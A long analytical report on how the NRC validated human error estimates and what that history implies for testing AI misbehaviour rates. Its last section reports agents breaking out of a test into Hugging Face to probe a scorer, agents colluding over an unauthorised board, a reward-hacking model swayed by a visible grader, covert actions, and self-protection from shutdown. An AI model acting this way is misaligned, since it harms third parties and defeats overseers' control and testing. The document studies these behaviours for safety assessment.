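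The experiment also cast doubt on the usual treatment of dependence. All seven crews that let the steam generators run dry started feed and bleed within the next 25 minutes, soon enough to protect the core. Most teams had used dependence rules based on THERP, and many of their estimates of the probability that crews would fail again were too high. The empty steam generators had given the crews new evidence that something was wrong. The organisers concluded that analysts should consider how the plant changes between two failures as well as whether the same people are involved. At Three Mile Island, however, the crew held to a mistaken belief despite two hours of new evidence, so it would be rash to conclude from seven crews that a first failure usually helps crews avoid a second.

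### Two teams, one method

Only one team applied nearly every method in the Halden study, so the study could not show how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the people using them. The NRC organised a second study to find out. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes the main findings, and *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) gives the full account.

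Four crews of five operators took part, using a US plant's training simulator. Nine teams of analysts made predictions, with at least two teams using each of four methods: SPAR-H, ASEP, ATHEANA and a combination supported by EPRI. This time the analysts could visit the plant, interview trainers and watch a crew in training, as they would for a real risk assessment.

All four crews failed the hardest task, protecting the seals of the reactor's main pumps after they lost their cooling. A separate electrical fault had set off so many alarms that it was hard to see what had happened. Three of the four crews failed to isolate a broken steam generator tube after another accident. No crew failed either of the two easier tasks.

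For most tasks, teams using the same method produced estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. This was closer agreement than the organisers might have expected from the Halden study, possibly because some analysts had taken part in both studies or because they knew US plants better. SPAR-H, which the NRC's analysts use to assess violations, appeared less consistent than the other methods, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from comparing two teams.

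The widest disagreement was over the easiest task, a broken tube with no complications and two to three hours to deal with it. Every team correctly ranked it as the easiest, but their estimates differed by about a factor of 1,000, partly because some teams accounted for the crew correcting its own mistakes and others did not. Liao and colleagues concluded that specialists do not agree on how reliable people are when conditions are good. On other tasks, teams made different assumptions about the time available, divided the task differently, or used a method's performance shaping factors to cover a problem that its developers had left out.

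### What a few crews cannot show

Even 14 crews, a large number for a simulator experiment, are very few for measuring a low probability. If a task has a true HEP of 0.001, there is a 99 percent chance that all 14 crews will succeed. If the true HEP is 0.05, the chance is still 49 percent. At the imaginary plant, those two values would give core damage frequencies of 44 and 93 per million reactor-years, and 14 successes would do little to show which was right. To establish with 95 percent confidence that an HEP is below 0.001, researchers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

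A small experiment is much better at detecting an estimate that is far too low. If an analyst gives a task an HEP of 0.1 and seven of 14 crews fail it, the estimate was probably too low, because the odds against at least that many failures at an HEP of 0.1 are more than 5,000 to 1. The finding that teams were too optimistic about the hardest tasks is therefore fairly secure. It is still largely unknown whether their estimates were accurate for ordinary tasks, which make up most of the operator actions in a risk model.

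Analysts cannot use the failure rates from Halden directly in a risk model either. The organisers designed some of the accidents to be harder than those analysts usually study, and they often set stricter deadlines, so a crew could fail a task and still save the reactor. Each crew had three people, fewer than at its home plant, and worked with computer screens instead of its usual panels. These conditions probably made the tasks harder. Operators in a simulator also know that nobody will be hurt, which could make them calmer or less careful. Neither study covered errors in maintenance.

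### IDHEAS and its data

No method had done best on every task, so the Halden organisers recommended combining the strengths of several. The NRC and EPRI had begun to develop such a method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), for accidents that start inside a plant at full power. The NRC also developed a general version, IDHEAS-G, from which it can derive methods for particular uses, such as IDHEAS-ECA for event and condition assessment. Nearly 15 years after the commissioners asked for one model or a guide to several, they had a family of related methods.

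An IDHEAS analyst starts with the mental functions a task requires of people. At the imaginary plant, the operator must detect that the water level is falling, understand that the emergency pump has failed, decide to start the backup and carry out the action. A fifth function covers coordination between teams. The analyst identifies how each relevant function could fail and which conditions would make that failure more likely.

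IDHEAS-ECA divides those conditions into two groups. Three of them set a base probability: how familiar the situation is, how complex the task is, and whether the crew has complete and reliable information. Seventeen others, such as staffing, noise and fatigue, modify the base. Each has a weight, where 1 means no effect and 3 means that the condition alone would triple the probability. For one way of failing, the calculation is

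HEP = base × [1 + (*w*₁ − 1) + (*w*₂ − 1) + …] ÷ recovery factor.

The recovery factor reduces the result if the crew is likely to catch its own mistake. If more than one of the first three conditions is poor, the analyst gets the base by combining their probabilities as if they were independent.

SPAR-H and many older methods multiply the effects of different conditions, but here the analyst adds them. Suppose the base probability is 0.01, three modifiers each have a weight of 3, and there is no credit for recovery. Adding each weight's excess over 1 gives 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0.07, while multiplying the weights gives 0.01 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 0.27. With the same judgements about the crew, the imaginary plant's core damage frequency would be 113 per million reactor-years if the analyst adds and 313 if the analyst multiplies.

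The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory whether this formula had a sound technical basis. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023), Baweja, Coles and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed eight developers and researchers of HRA methods. None of the methods they discussed separated base conditions from modifiers in this way. The developers generally said they had multiplied effects by historical convention. The few papers that examined the question gave more support to adding, but most of the developers believed that conditions influence one another, which could be a reason to multiply. Baweja and colleagues concluded that existing evidence neither supported nor ruled out the NRC's separation of base conditions from modifiers, and they recommended experiments that vary three conditions at a time.

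The numbers in IDHEAS have a broader basis than the formula does. In the draft report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sorted published error data into 27 tables. The sources include nuclear plants and simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement. An analyst can now trace a figure to the evidence behind it, which was often impossible with older methods. But Xing and colleagues still have to assume that an error rate from one setting applies in another, as Swain did when he borrowed figures from weapons work.

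Training simulators could reduce the need to borrow data. Licensed crews practise in them throughout their careers, and if instructors record successes as well as failures, researchers can calculate a failure rate. The NRC has built a database for this purpose, the Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application (SACADA). IDHEAS-G's developers worked out how to match SACADA's records to their categories.

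Records of rare emergencies will still accumulate slowly. The crews at Halden practised feed and bleed after a loss of water only once every six years at their home plant. With 14 crews, that plant would need almost 1,300 years to produce 3,000 attempts. Researchers therefore have to pool results from many plants and from tasks they judge similar, and that judgement can be wrong.

### Whether acceptance came too early

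The dates support the view that acceptance came before validation. The NRC had been using operator error estimates in licensing decisions for about a decade before anyone published a large comparison with real crews, which found serious faults. The agency's specialists now partly concede the point. Xing and colleagues write that the uncertainties in conventional methods are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. The same sequence has recurred with the new methods. In a 2021 report, the NRC described IDHEAS-ECA as a proven and useful method for its decisions, but also listed validation of the IDHEAS-G model for calculating HEPs as a subject for further research. Baweja and colleagues reviewed the formula two years later.

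Defenders of the NRC can reply that it never needed very accurate estimates, because a licence change under Regulatory Guide 1.174 does not rest on the calculated risk alone. Many decisions would be the same even if an HEP were wrong by a factor of ten, and the ASEP estimates were wrong by only a factor of two on average. If the NRC had waited for 3,000 attempts at every task, it would meanwhile have licensed plants under rules that largely left out how operators fail.

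This is a reasonable defence of using imperfect estimates, but a weaker defence of leaving them untested for so long. A regulator needs some idea of how large the error in an estimate is to know that a decision can tolerate it, and before the Halden tests the NRC had little evidence of this for whole crews. Ranking tasks requires less accuracy than calculating a total risk, but some of the teams at Halden got the ranking wrong too. The errors were worst for hard tasks with misleading instruments, where teams tended to be too optimistic.

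The defence therefore works best where equipment dominates the risk or the margins are large. It is much weaker where a single human error probability can determine the outcome, which can happen when a licensee replaces an automatic signal with operator action or when the NRC grades a violation.

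## Two other behaviour estimates the NRC did not accept in the same way

The NRC accepted operator error estimates before the large tests with crews were done, so proof of accuracy cannot explain why it accepted them. In the same decades, it considered two other estimates of this kind but did not accept them in the same way. One was the effect of a company's management on its plant's risk, and the other was the probability of software failure in a digital control system.

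### Turning management into a number

The NRC had good reasons to study management. Its own inquiry into Three Mile Island had blamed management more than hardware. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost all water supply to its steam generators, and in March 1987 the agency shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania because operators were sleeping on duty. Wellock (2021), in *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment*, writes that perhaps no other nuclear regulator has supported research on organisations as generously or applied it as cautiously. NRC officials had long believed that they should regulate power plants and not people. They feared that a company would stop feeling responsible for safety if they told it how to run its business.

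The first large project began at Pacific Northwest Laboratory. In *Organizational Analysis and Safety for Utilities with Nuclear Power Plants*, Osborn, Olson and colleagues (1983) used general research about organisations to model how a company's structure might affect safety. J. N. Sorensen later reviewed this and similar work in *Safety Culture* (2002), a survey for the NRC's advisory committee. To include management in a risk estimate, researchers had to define an attribute, such as managers' attention to safety, and measure it at real plants. They then had to show that it correlated with some record of safety, and convert a bad score into higher failure probabilities.

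The imaginary plant shows how much depends on the conversion. Suppose that bad management doubles the failure probabilities of both pumps and of the operator. The accident sequence then has a frequency of

0.1 × 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.006) = 0.000052, or 52 per million reactor-years,

four times the original 13. If bad management raises each probability by only a tenth, the answer is about 16, and if it raises each tenfold, the answer is 1,300. An HEP affects the sequences that contain one operator action, but a management factor can affect nearly every entry in the model.

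Researchers could not establish the right multiplier from accidents because core damage was too rare to distinguish one plant from another, so they used measures such as unplanned shutdowns, incident reports and violations instead. In 1984 the Pacific Northwest team found that plants with more levels of management had more hardware failures but complied better with regulations. The team found no significant link between operators' examination scores and the number of incidents caused by personnel errors. An analyst could not tell from these results whether to raise or lower the risk estimate for a plant with an extra level of management.

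Researchers in other industries had more accidents to work with. Donald and Canter, whose work the NRC survey describes, questioned workers at ten chemical plants and found that nine of their ten measures of safety attitudes correlated with accident rates. But the workers reported their own accidents in the same questionnaire, which could have created some of the correlation. And a company that prevents burns and falls may be no better than others at preventing a rare failure of several safety systems.

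A second NRC programme, centred on Brookhaven National Laboratory, studied how organisations worked in practice. Its researchers used interviews, questionnaires and observation to measure about 20 factors, including communication, training and how managers set priorities. The published data came from one fossil-fuel plant and two nuclear plants. The team had chosen both nuclear plants partly for their excellent safety records, so it could learn little about what distinguishes a good plant from a bad one.

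Even without better data, analysts could have used expert judgement, as they had for operator error. In 1994 Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis proposed tracing a maintenance job from the first request to the final test, including the checks at each stage. Experts would compare pairs of organisational factors to judge which mattered more at each step, and analysts would use the resulting weights to adjust failure probabilities. A study for the Swedish regulator used experts to reduce 78 possible indicators to five and included a formula for how those five affected risk. The NRC could have adopted such a method, since the evidence for it was not obviously worse than the evidence for some early operator error estimates.

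### Why the NRC stopped

The researchers needed access to plants, and companies had little reason to welcome them. *Staff Requirements* (Chilk 1990) records that the NRC's chairman offered to intercede with company managements when researchers had trouble getting in. Companies already disliked the agency's periodic grading of their performance, which they considered subjective and which had faced a legal challenge. A validated measure of management might have made the grades fairer, but it would also have made bad ones harder to dispute.

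Research on organizational factors also met resistance inside the NRC. *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), a blog essay on Wellock's article, reports that engineers at the agency dismissed the methods of their colleague Valerie Barnes, a research psychologist, as "fluffy" and of little use in regulation. In *NRC Research on Organizational Factors* (1990), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supported the programme but worried that it focused too much on producing numbers for risk assessments. Harold Lewis, a committee member who had chaired the review of WASH-1400, thought the NRC should apply what people already knew about management instead of paying for more research.

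In February 1993 the NRC's research office proposed to stop funding research on organisational factors after that fiscal year. It considered further research poor value until someone had determined that these factors could be "reliably integrated into PRA models". The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could not agree on a response. In its *Review of Organizational Factors Research Program* (1993), four members called the research office's condition a catch-22, because the researchers had to develop and validate their measurements before they could show that the measurements worked in a risk model. The NRC had spent $3.8 million since 1987, and the contractors thought they could produce something usable for another $1.5 million over three years.

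The four members compared the state of the research with that of PRA at the start of WASH-1400, when many people dismissed PRA as a theoretical exercise. The comparison is partly fair, since the government had paid for risk assessment long before anyone could show that it was reliable. But the four conceded that organisational performance might be too complex and changeable to include in a PRA. They mainly wanted tools to help inspectors and managers, and they pointed out that Sweden, Britain and France were then running programmes on organisations without trying to put the results into risk models.

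In November 1993 a senior research official told the commissioners that the work had reached an "impasse" and had required a lot of resources, according to an NRC transcript (1993). He also recalled that when the agency cut its human factors research in 1985, it kept only the work on human reliability analysis. Analysts needed HEPs to complete their risk models but did not need a term for management.

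The NRC later sponsored another model of how management contributes to risk, which Gertman, Hallbert and colleagues (1998) describe in *Management and organizational factors research*. None of these models became a routine part of plant risk assessments, and the estimates remained a research result, which is the first level of acceptance.

### Safety culture without a probability

In 2000 the NRC introduced an oversight process for working plants that relied heavily on performance indicators but had none for human performance or for management's attention to safety. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Human Factors Subcommittee* (2000) records a discrepancy that NRC staff described to a panel of advisers that March. Risk models attributed about 10 to 50 percent of risk to people, but people had contributed to two-thirds to four-fifths of the most significant recent events. George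 Apostolakis, the panel's chairman, suggested that the models might not reflect operating experience. Idaho researchers had also analysed 35 events and found that errors with delayed effects, such as poor maintenance or incomplete testing, outnumbered those with immediate effects by four to one.

Two years later, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the reactor's steel lid. According to Wellock, the plant had come dangerously close to a serious loss of cooling water. The NRC then revised its oversight to include qualitative findings from the research it had abandoned. In 2011 the commissioners issued a policy statement on safety culture, meaning the priority that a company and its staff give to safety. Inspectors can now examine the culture at a plant whose performance has deteriorated badly, but their findings do not change the plant's calculated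 core damage frequency.

Wellock thinks the oversight programme became stable only once the NRC made room for expertise on safety culture. The blog essay draws a much harsher conclusion from the same history, that the agency still cannot take organisational failures seriously. The two judgements are partly compatible, because an oversight process can cause fewer disputes with the industry and still detect bad management too late.

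### Whether software has a failure probability

The first dispute about software was whether an estimated failure rate meant anything. Unlike a pump, a program does not wear out, and given the same inputs and internal state it produces the same output every time. Some engineers concluded that a program is either correct or incorrect and has no failure rate. Others replied that the inputs vary unpredictably, so a hidden fault causes failures at unpredictable times.

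Suppose the program that starts the imaginary plant's emergency pump has a fault that makes it fail only when two water level sensors disagree by a certain amount. If they disagree by that amount in one of every 5,000 emergencies, the program fails with probability 0.0002 per emergency. The Lewis Committee's objection to the Browns Ferry valve calculation applies here too, because an engineer who knows about the fault should correct it instead of estimating how often it will cause a failure. The probability is useful only for faults that nobody has found, and then it partly reflects the analyst's ignorance of whether any exist.

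In 1997 a National Research Council committee reported to the NRC in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*. It acknowledged the controversy but agreed that analysts could use a software failure probability in a PRA to judge how much digital systems contributed to risk. The committee thought it better to include an uncertain figure than to leave software failures out. Swain had defended his operator error rates in much the same way in 1963. The NRC later paid Brookhaven to study methods for estimating software failure probabilities, including statistical testing and expert judgement.

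A computer can quickly run software through the 3,000 or so trials needed to check a failure probability of 0.001, which is impractical with crews. The results are useful only if the test inputs resemble those of real emergencies, including combinations that the programmers did not foresee. After a change to the program, the old tests may no longer apply.

Identical copies of a program also share its faults. If the same software has to start both of the imaginary plant's pumps and fails once in 1,000 demands, it adds 0.1 × 0.001 core melts per reactor-year, or 100 per million reactor-years. If it fails once in 100,000 demands, it adds only 1 per million. The NRC has mostly avoided having to choose between such figures. Under a 1993 policy, designers must consider what happens if a shared fault disables the digital safety system and, where necessary, provide a different means of performing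 the function. If the imaginary plant had a separate, hard-wired starter that failed once in 100 demands, even software that failed once in 1,000 demands would add only about 1 core melt per million reactor-years.

Analysts still put software failures into risk models, usually with a deliberately high probability or a range of probabilities to see whether the result changes. In 2023 the commissioners allowed applicants to use risk information to justify other ways of dealing with shared faults. A software failure probability can therefore influence a decision, but the NRC has no generally accepted method for calculating it and relies mainly on design measures.

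### Which differences mattered

| Point of comparison | Operator error | Management | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | One failure at a defined task | No agreed definition | One failure on demand, with a disputed probability |
| Handbook | Available in draft from 1980 | Experimental methods | Several methods, none standard |
| Data | Few, many from other kinds of work | Surveys at a few plants | Many tests possible, but realism uncertain |
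| Industry's interest | Could support requests for relief | Mostly opposed | Wanted digital equipment |
| Place in the risk model | A separate entry | Spread across many entries | A separate entry, with shared failures |
| Written requirements | PRA standard from 2002 | Qualitative inspection guidance | Mainly rules for design and backups |

The sources most directly support two causes, both in the case of management. When the research office proposed to stop the work, it cited the lack of a reliable way to include management in the risk model. Wellock names industry resistance, along with inconclusive research, as a reason the NRC abandoned the work. *Organizational safety factors research lessons learned*, an Idaho contractor's report for the NRC, also concluded that future success depended on cooperation from regulators, contractors and the industry.

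Software had a place in the risk model, and companies wanted to replace ageing controls with digital ones, but neither factor was enough to make the NRC rely on software failure probabilities as it did on HEPs. The availability of a backup may explain the difference. An engineer can assume that a program will fail and install a backup, but the plant needs its operators, so a regulator cannot assume that they will fail at everything. This explanation fits the NRC's policy, although the policy does not prove that a lack of alternatives made operator error estimates acceptable.

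An agreed unit of analysis probably also helped HRA win acceptance. The NRC survey identifies inconsistent terminology as a major difficulty in safety culture research, since two teams could use the same term but measure different things. HRA specialists disagreed about almost every performance shaping factor, but they could agree on whether a crew had started a pump.

All three estimates lacked good evidence about severe accidents, but the NRC still accepted the one for operators, so a shortage of data can't fully explain why it treated the other two differently. The NRC appears to have held the organisational research to a higher standard. That research had to show a reliable connection to risk before it could continue, whereas reviewers of operator error estimates in the 1980s had settled for consistency among experts.

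The record shows little more than a correlation between the NRC's acceptance of the estimates and either the handbook or the written requirements. Swain and Guttmann's handbook made the estimates easier to produce and check, but the NRC paid for the handbook because it already wanted them. The first edition of the PRA standard may have made their use routine, but it came out four years after the agency had begun to weigh them in licence changes, so it cannot explain why the NRC first accepted them.

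## Which of these steps AI propensity claims could repeat

When Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for AI in 2024, developers' safety policies relied mostly on inability claims, which get harder to defend as models improve. Containment claims lost credibility in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that OpenAI should not rely only on sandboxing, which means running a model in a sealed-off computing environment. Developers increasingly have to claim that their models are unlikely to misbehave even where they could, and outsiders have to decide whether to believe them.

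The NRC took these steps over more than thirty years, whereas AI developers have begun several of them within a few months, mostly without a regulator.

### Counting clean runs

An error estimate needs an event that two people would count in the same way. Some misbehaviour by models, such as an agent opening a computer it has no permission to use, is as easy to count as a crew's failure to start a pump. "Scheming" is harder to count because people use the word for a range of things. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, narrows the question in *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) to whether a model ever tries to subvert the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Apollo thinks a developer can safely continue only if it can claim that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests found no tendency towards it, that the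 model never attempted it while working inside the company, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Data are much easier to collect than they were for reactor crews, since a developer can run one test thousands of times. Suppose a model gets through *n* runs without misbehaving. The 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate *p* is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

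(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For 3,000 runs, *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | About 1 in 20 | 50,000 |
| 300 | About 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million | 1 |

A failure rate of one in 1,000 is respectable for an operator who may never face the emergency in question, but a popular model that performs a million tasks a day would fail 1,000 times a day at that rate. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) warns that minor risks may become intolerable when a technology repeats them on a vast scale.

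Developers can use published methods to estimate how a model will behave over more runs than they can test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers at Anthropic estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful response, even when the probability was tiny. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they tried more prompts, so they could forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The forecast depends on real users sending the same sort of prompts.

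Developers could publish bounds and forecasts like these today for any well-defined behaviour under stated test conditions. They cannot yet turn them into a failure rate for real use, because nobody has shown that the tests sample it fairly. Bloomfield and Rushby think that testing a model without understanding how it works gives very low confidence, and that the field lacks theories for getting "from something measured to something useful".

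### One model, many copies

The formula treats 3,000 runs as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a developer gets them by running 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, there are really only 30 results, and the upper bound rises to almost 1 in 10. Models usually vary somewhat from run to run, so the truth lies in between. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, the 3,000 runs are worth about

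3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 275,

which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 90. A developer that reports only the total number of runs has left out the figure that matters most.

Copies can also fail together in use. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of joining an attack, on average about one would join. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the Hugging Face attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, so one agent's behaviour could affect another's.

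The same difficulty arises when one model monitors another. If an agent misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks and an independent monitor misses 5 percent of those cases, about 1 task in 20,000 goes wrong unnoticed. If the monitor is a copy of the agent and misses half, about 1 in 2,000 does. This is the old problem of a second operator who relies on the same displays as the first. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers cannot simply assume components fail independently, even when separate teams developed them.

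Replacing the model weakens the inference again. Suppose 3,000 independent clean runs put the old version's failure rate at no more than 1 in 1,000, but there is a 10 percent chance that retraining has raised it to 1 in 20. The average of the two possibilities is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059, or about 1 in 170.

Most of that comes from the possible change, and the old runs contain no information about it. Sixty new runs would probably reveal it, because a model that fails once in 20 attempts has less than a 5 percent chance of completing 60 without a failure. Restoring the bound of 1 in 1,000 requires repeating all 3,000 runs. This is practical for a short automated test, which is an advantage over testing crews, but less practical if each run is a long project that an expert has to read through afterwards.

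### Reviewers inside the companies

Outsiders largely neglected the operator error estimates in WASH-1400. Outsiders do test AI models, but until recently they usually saw only the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo found no evidence that the model's risk of catastrophic scheming was substantially higher than that of the models it was compared with. This is a comparison, the second level of acceptance, and it would hold even if every model in the group were dangerous. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

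In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began receiving "employee-like access" in October. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms, which include company laptops and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) describe what Apollo may do.

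| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Models, safety practices and risk management | Apollo's four claims about subversion |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Freely with approved staff; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic has waived its right to block reports and may ask for removals only in narrow categories | OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
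| Findings from conversations | No special condition reported | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own proof |

Under another agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game a test. This is the closest match to the Lewis Committee's review, because Transluce will examine the method as well as the results. Goodfire, the fourth organisation, will study the inner workings of models mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks its role looks more like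 contract work.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that outsiders find their blind spots by talking with employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before the agreements for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The story also raises the question of who will pay the evaluators.

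Outside review of propensity claims has therefore begun, and Anthropic's reviewers have better terms than the reviewers of WASH-1400 had. No law requires either company to continue. Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not assess is probably the most valuable term in its agreement, because readers can then tell whether Apollo found no problem or was unable to check.

### Investigating an accident

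METR's August report shows that evaluators can already investigate an AI accident. Besides counting the participants, METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. That is a cause a developer can act on, as the misleading light and the operators' training were at Three Mile Island.

Models are easier to study than crews in one respect, because researchers can recreate the conditions and run them again. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic did something like this in August 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*. Many automatically graded training tasks are faulty or impossible, so a model can earn rewards by cheating on them. The researchers trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, on the worst such tasks they could find and called it Hacker Opus. It readily hacked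 its way out of a simulation of the Hugging Face conditions. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers added a message that it would be graded and made a grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

A single failure rate for Hacker Opus would be wrong both with and without the grader, much like a single human error probability for the relief valve task at Halden. The experiment also supports the idea that models have performance shaping factors, although the important ones may be nothing like stress or fatigue. It does not show that the same training caused the attack on Hugging Face, because the researchers deliberately built a bad model.

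Accidents are still a poor basis for estimating rates. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 incidents that the state attorney general says show a loss of control. Eighty incidents in 80,000 comparable tasks would be alarming, but 80 in 80 billion would be a far lower rate, and nobody outside the company can supply the number of tasks. OpenAI has proposed that developers keep agents' records in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, which would help establish both causes and counts.

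Lack of access is the obstacle to routine investigations. The inquiry after the attack depended on OpenAI's cooperation, since OpenAI counts it among its work with outside evaluators. President Carter's commission, by contrast, could investigate Three Mile Island without an invitation from the plant's owner.

### A filing from every developer

In 1988 the NRC could ask every reactor owner for a risk analysis under oath because each owner held an NRC licence. Training an AI model in the United States requires no comparable federal licence. The closest thing to a common duty is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to independent assessments.

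The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. It could ask every large developer selling in Europe for propensity estimates in a common form. The plant examinations suggest that many of the first estimates would be poor, but the common form would make differences between developers visible, and some of those differences would reveal a fault in a model or a test.

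The main technical obstacle is that developers use different tests. Anthropic and OpenAI tried a partial remedy in 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether models would, among other things, flatter users, protect themselves from shutdown or help people misuse them. With some outside safeguards switched off, Anthropic's researchers found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models aligned as well as their own or better. A month later, OpenAI and Apollo reported that o3 had acted covertly in 13 percent of their test runs. The two findings are compatible, because the first compares models and the second counts covert actions in scenarios built to provoke them. A regulator that received only one of them could easily be misled.

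Developers could file their estimates now, at modest cost. A useful filing would give the number of different scenarios as well as the number of runs, the model version, and any changes since the test. The United States still lacks an authority with the power to require these filings. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have suggested shared standards that would require a company to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to cross a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they left open how to enforce the standards and what governments would do. Amodei had presented his own legislative proposals a few hours earlier.

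### Stopping a release and permitting one

OpenAI proposed a further use for propensity evidence on 28 September 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable). It would like these documents to eventually become full safety cases, but calls the rigour of aviation or nuclear power an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the contents, including checks of the training data, a penalty for models that exploit their tests, and monitors that automatically pause a run. The guidelines cover only the model's training, not its use.

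The same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI has since confirmed that it held the model back to meet its safety standards. So propensity evidence has already stopped a major product release, at least for a time.

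This does not mean that such evidence is good enough to approve a product, because a small test can refute a claimed failure rate but can do very little to support it. In an invented example, a developer claims a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a tester does 20 runs. If the model fails three times, the claim is almost certainly false, because the chance of three or more failures at that rate is about one in a million. If all 20 runs are clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 1 in 7.

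The failures also do not have to come from a representative sample. If a model attacks a stranger's computer in any situation that could plausibly arise, the developer has a reason to stop. A record without failures supports a release only if the tests cover the situations that matter, and somebody has to argue that they do.

Repeated testing makes a clean record even weaker evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, and the developer retrains and retests whenever it fails. If ten versions in a row are equally dangerous, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A developer should therefore report the failed versions along with the one it wants to release. A test result that leads a company to delay its own product deserves more trust than a clean result that lets it sell, because the company loses money by delaying.

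OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends more on monitoring and on sandboxes without live internet access. This resembles the third level of acceptance, at which an estimate is one input among several. Alignment becomes more important as a model gains wider access, so propensity claims matter most after release, when a mistake can affect the most people.

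The harder part to copy is the numerical threshold. For illustration, Buhl and colleagues define an unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and other safeguards stop all but one in a million of its misbehaviours from becoming such an event. To stay under the limit, the model could misbehave at most once in

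365,000,000 × 0.000001 × 10,000,000 = 3.65 billion tasks.

A tester would need about 11 billion independent runs without a failure to show that, so behavioural tests alone cannot support a threshold like this one. The developer would need much stronger safeguards, or an understanding of the model good enough to replace most of the test runs.

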